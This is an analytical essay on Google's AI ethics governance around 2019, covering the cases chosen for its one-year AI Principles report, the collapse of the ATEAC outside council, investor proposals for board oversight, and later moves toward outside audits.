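Neither example appears in the one-year report, and all three cases it describes went ahead. Google had already announced the facial recognition hold on its own blog, so commercial secrecy can't explain leaving it out, though it might explain why Google did not describe other refusals.

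Google made a similar selection in 2020, when its three cases were Face Match, the celebrity tool and a research paper on evading software that detects deepfakes (realistic fake images or videos of a person). Reviewers worried that the paper would help people make deepfakes, but decided that it would also help others build better detectors. Google published the paper and withheld the researchers' model, much as it had done with text-to-speech. All six cases detailed in the two reports went ahead in some form.

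Three approvals would be weak evidence about the refusal rate even if Google had picked the cases at random. If reviewers rejected a quarter of all projects, three random cases would all be approvals about 42 per cent of the time. If they rejected only one project in twenty, that would happen about 86 per cent of the time. But Google chose the cases itself, and a company writing about its own ethics has a reason to choose projects that ended well.

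The approvals show that when the reviewers wanted a project to go ahead, they looked for a way to keep most of the benefit while restricting the riskiest part, such as the code or the list of permitted customers. None of the six cases shows a project that was too harmful to approve even with such restrictions. Outsiders did not learn of examples closer to that limit, such as the ATRC's ruling on emotion recognition, until Reuters reported them in 2021.

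## The failed outside council and what outsiders could check

In 2019 Google gave outsiders no stated role in reviewing individual projects. It did plan to put some of its hardest questions to an Advanced Technology External Advisory Council (ATEAC), but the council lasted nine days and never met.

### Nine days in spring 2019

Google promised an outside advisory group in December 2018, in the post that described its three internal review groups. Google's *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019) announced the eight members on 26 March. Five were academics: Alessandro Acquisti (the economics of privacy), Bubacarr Bah (mathematics), Joanna Bryson (AI and its ethics), De Kai (language technology) and Luciano Floridi (philosophy). The others were William Burns, a former US deputy secretary of state; Dyan Gibbens, who ran Trumbull, a company working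 on drones and automation; and Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

The council was to serve through 2019 and meet four times, starting in April. Google planned to publish a summary of the discussions, and VentureBeat's *Google gathers an external panel to consider AI challenges* (2019) reported that it would appear by the end of the year. Google mentioned facial recognition and fairness in machine learning as likely topics but did not state any powers for the council. The agenda was also open, and NDTV's *Google launches global council to advise on AI and tech ethics* quoted Kent Walker, Google's senior vice president for global affairs, as wanting to "see what agenda they want to set".

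Acquisti withdrew from the council on 30 March, writing on Twitter that it was not "the right forum" for him. On 1 April, Google employees published a letter calling for James's removal. By late afternoon, 855 employees and 143 other people had signed it, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google employees are lining up to trash Google’s AI ethics council* (2019). Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Letter from Google employees calling for the removal of Kay Cole James* (2019) credits the letter to 2,476 employees. On 4 April, Google ended the council, saying it could not function as intended "in the current environment".

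### Objections to the members and to the design

Most of the protest concerned James. The Heritage Foundation opposed regulating carbon emissions, took a hard line on immigration and had argued against legal protections for LGBTQ people. An employee who helped draft the letter told MIT Technology Review that AI failures harm the same groups that Heritage's policies would harm. Researchers had already shown, for example, that some systems misidentified transgender people.

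O'Brien and Lerman report in *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny* that Bryson, a self-described liberal, thought political diversity on the council made sense. That is a fair argument for including a conservative, but it doesn't explain why Google chose this one.

The objection to Gibbens was about military work. Google (2019) wrote in its member biographies that Gibbens had managed engineering and logistics for Global Hawk, a US Air Force surveillance drone. Google had given up Project Maven only the year before. Someone who understood military drones could have helped the council judge where Google's ban on weapons should apply. But Google had not said it chose Gibbens for this expertise, and employees who had opposed Maven had reason to be suspicious.

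Other critics had objections to the council's design that would have applied to any eight members. Shortly after the cancellation, MIT Technology Review asked a dozen experts what had gone wrong and published their answers in *Hey Google, sorry you lost your ethics council*. Sam Gregory of Witness, a human rights group, said that such a body needed the authority to reject projects. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute wanted companies to publish how they chose board members and what the boards were responsible for. Without this information, Richardson argued, the public could not tell whether a board gave moral guidance or merely approved what the company had decided.

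Irina Raicu, who directed the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, thought four meetings a year were unlikely to change the direction of research or products. Google's figures support her view. Even if its "hundreds" of reviews meant only 200 a year, the council would have had to cover 50 projects at each meeting to get through them all, so it could have advised on a few general policies at most.

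Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quoted a proposal from Vox journalist Kelsey Piper that would have solved some of these problems without giving the board a veto. The board would meet more often and publish specific recommendations, and Google would say whether it had followed them and why. Outsiders could then have judged the quality of the advice and Google's reasons for rejecting it.

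Replacing James would have satisfied the petition, but the council would still have had no power. Giving the council a veto would have made the dispute over James worse, because employees would have had even more reason to care who held one of the eight votes.

Ben Wagner, an AI researcher in Vienna, told O'Brien and Lerman that the council was part of a trend of "ethics-washing", in which companies make a show of ethics to avoid regulation. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought companies' efforts to get outside views were a positive step overall, although a chief executive still had to decide which suggestions to adopt.

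### Bryson's case for the council

Bryson's *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* gives the best argument that cancelling the council was a loss. Bryson writes that Google had planned to spend the whole first meeting, at least a quarter of the time it expected from members, on a "stress test" of a facial recognition policy it had drafted internally. The Google staff Bryson had talked to seemed deeply worried about what the technology could do.

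Google had put its general-purpose facial recognition service on hold only a few months earlier, so this question was still open and the company could have changed the policy before customers depended on it. Bryson also argued that technology companies should act on what they know without waiting for governments to pass laws, which makes the quality of their internal policies important.

Google had told Bryson that, in choosing members, it wanted people who knew things it didn't, who came from a broad range of backgrounds, and who would criticize it bluntly but be willing to listen and change their minds. These criteria are reasonable, and it would have been better to include them in the announcement. Raicu complained that Google had announced the council without explaining how it had selected anyone.

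Bryson had agreed to serve on the council, so she was not a neutral judge of it. Nobody knows whether Google would have changed its policy after the meeting, or how frank its published summary would have been. But without the cancellation, eight outsiders would have examined a draft policy on one of Google's most sensitive technologies, and the public would have received some account of what they thought.

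### Google's explanation in the one-year report

In April, Google had blamed "the current environment" for the council's failure. In its one-year report in June, it admitted that it had not consulted enough about what expertise the council needed, what its role would be or how the company would use its views. The June explanation is more candid because it acknowledges Google's own mistakes. By admitting the last two, Google also conceded much of what critics had said about the council's design.

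The account is still incomplete. Google did not mention James, Gibbens, Acquisti's withdrawal or the petition. It also wrote that it had "considered" an external council and "announced the plan", although in March it had said the council was already established and had published the members' names. In its companion blog post, Google described its work with outsiders without mentioning the council.

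Google offered more of its existing outreach in place of the council. Experts can give good advice in closed meetings, and may speak more freely there than in public, but outsiders can't find out what the experts recommended or whether Google listened.

### The investors' proposal

Some of Alphabet's shareholders wanted its board of directors to oversee the company's societal risks. In its *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2019), the Boston investment firm Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge urged other shareholders to vote for a Societal Risk Oversight Committee. Independent directors would sit on the committee, which would have a public charter, review the social consequences of Alphabet's products and advise on strategy. They would have had far more leverage than ATEAC's members, because a board can replace a chief executive.

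The firm cited ATEAC's collapse as evidence that Alphabet's existing arrangements were inadequate. It also complained that Alphabet told investors too little about the responsibilities, reporting lines and membership of its internal ethics bodies, and about how they fitted together. For information on these bodies, the firm relied on Bloomberg's April article about the ATRC, an executive panel that was Google's most powerful AI review group but that Google had not named.

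Alphabet opposed the proposal in its *Notice of 2019 Annual Meeting of Stockholders and Proxy Statement*, dated 30 April 2019. It replied that the board already had overall responsibility for risk and that the audit committee had discussed the social effects of technology. It also cited the AI Principles and the review structure that Google had described in December. Alphabet argued that a new committee would duplicate existing work "with no incremental benefit".

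This reply shows that the directors had discussed some social risks, but the audit committee's examples included election interference, content quality and free job training. Alphabet did not say that the directors had discussed any AI Principles review, or that the executives who decided the hardest cases reported to them. It listed the reviewers' professions, which Google had already made public, but did not answer the investors' question about reporting lines.

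Shareholders rejected the proposal on 19 June 2019. According to CRN's *Google Shareholders Reject Proposal To Break Up Company*, Alphabet opposed the proposal, and Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, controlled 51.3 per cent of the votes. That was enough to defeat it even if every other shareholder had supported it. The founders' class of shares carried ten votes each, which gave them this majority even though a shareholder's statement in the proxy document put their holding at less than 13 per cent of Alphabet's stock. The defeat therefore shows very little about what other investors thought of Google's disclosures.

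Google addressed part of the investors' complaint in its one-year report, published the same month, by describing the duties of its three review groups. But Google didn't name the decision-makers or say whether anyone reported on their decisions to the board.

### Judgements made after the report

Very few people outside Google seem to have published an assessment of the one-year report. Much of the criticism that readers might connect with it predates the report. ARTICLE 19 objected to the Principles' lack of transparency when they were new, and experts criticised ATEAC in April 2019.

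The closest thing to a later assessment is another *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* from Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge, dated 11 May 2020, though it concerns Alphabet's oversight of human rights in general. By then the firm had many more allies. In November 2019, more than 80 institutional investors, who managed or advised on nearly $10 trillion, had asked Alphabet for a dialogue on these issues. According to the notice, Alphabet refused, and it had also cut its quarterly calls on environmental, social and governance matters from an hour to 30 minutes and taken no live questions on the most recent one.

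The investors called the AI Principles a good start, but said that Google had not based them on human rights norms. Almost a year after the one-year report, they were still asking Alphabet to disclose who was responsible for what. They were campaigning for votes, so they had an incentive to stress the gaps, but they also had money at stake and therefore reason to read Google's disclosures closely. Alphabet (2020) reported that their proposal for a human rights committee also failed.

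Later evidence about the review process is mixed. In Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022), Google engineer Blake Lemoine said that the company was heading in the right direction, but that teams which sought ethics reviews, such as YouTube, were exceptions. His comments may not describe the 2019 process, because Google had reorganised its ethics work since then.

Not all investors have become more worried. In June 2026, a proposal to add AI oversight to the audit committee's charter won only 3.73 per cent of the vote, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026). The founders' voting power can't fully explain this, because a proposal at the same meeting to give every share one vote won 31 per cent. Most of the shareholders who voted against the board on that proposal did not do so on AI oversight.

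### What a reader could check

A reader of the one-year report in 2019 could have checked its main claims about as follows.

| Question | Could a reader check? |
|---|---|
| Did Google publish the papers and tools? | Yes, from the list in the appendix |
| How many projects did it review? | No, Google said only "hundreds" |
| What share did it refuse or change? | No, Google gave no figure |
| Who made the decisions? | No, Google described groups but named nobody |
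| What were the reasons? | Only in the three cases Google chose |

Outsiders can check the papers and tools most easily, but these provide the least evidence of whether the Principles constrained Google. The company could have published exact numbers of reviews, changes and refusals without identifying any customer or unreleased product.

Google showed later in 2019 that it could disclose more about a sensitive product. It commissioned Business for Social Responsibility (BSR) to carry out a human rights impact assessment of its Celebrity Recognition tool. This structured study of how the tool could harm people's rights used the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies should identify and prevent such harms and account for how they deal with them. In a passage that Loring, Wolcott & Coolidge quoted, Alphabet said the assessment had played "an essential role"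 in shaping the tool's capabilities and the policies around it.

The public received a summary of the assessment, so readers knew who had examined the product and by what standard. They could also compare the assessors' concerns with the restrictions Google adopted. But for the text-to-speech paper, they had only Google's description of its own reasoning.

BSR's assessment was also limited, because Google chose the assessor and the product, and a summary leaves out some of the evidence. The investors welcomed the assessment but pointed out that it covered only one technology. They wanted Alphabet to start with its most serious human rights risks and choose products for assessment on that basis, an approach that would probably not have put a celebrity recognition tool first.

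### Outside auditors in 2026

Google's annual AI reports, including the 2026 edition, are still the company's own accounts of its work. Outside auditors may soon examine some of that work, since Reuters reported in December 2026 that Google had agreed to hire them.

An auditor with access to Google's library of past reviews could count the refusals and check whether similar projects received similar treatment, which nobody outside the company could do in 2019. But the public would learn the results only if Google or the auditor published them. The auditor would have fewer firm promises to test, because Google removed the four exclusions from its Principles in 2025.
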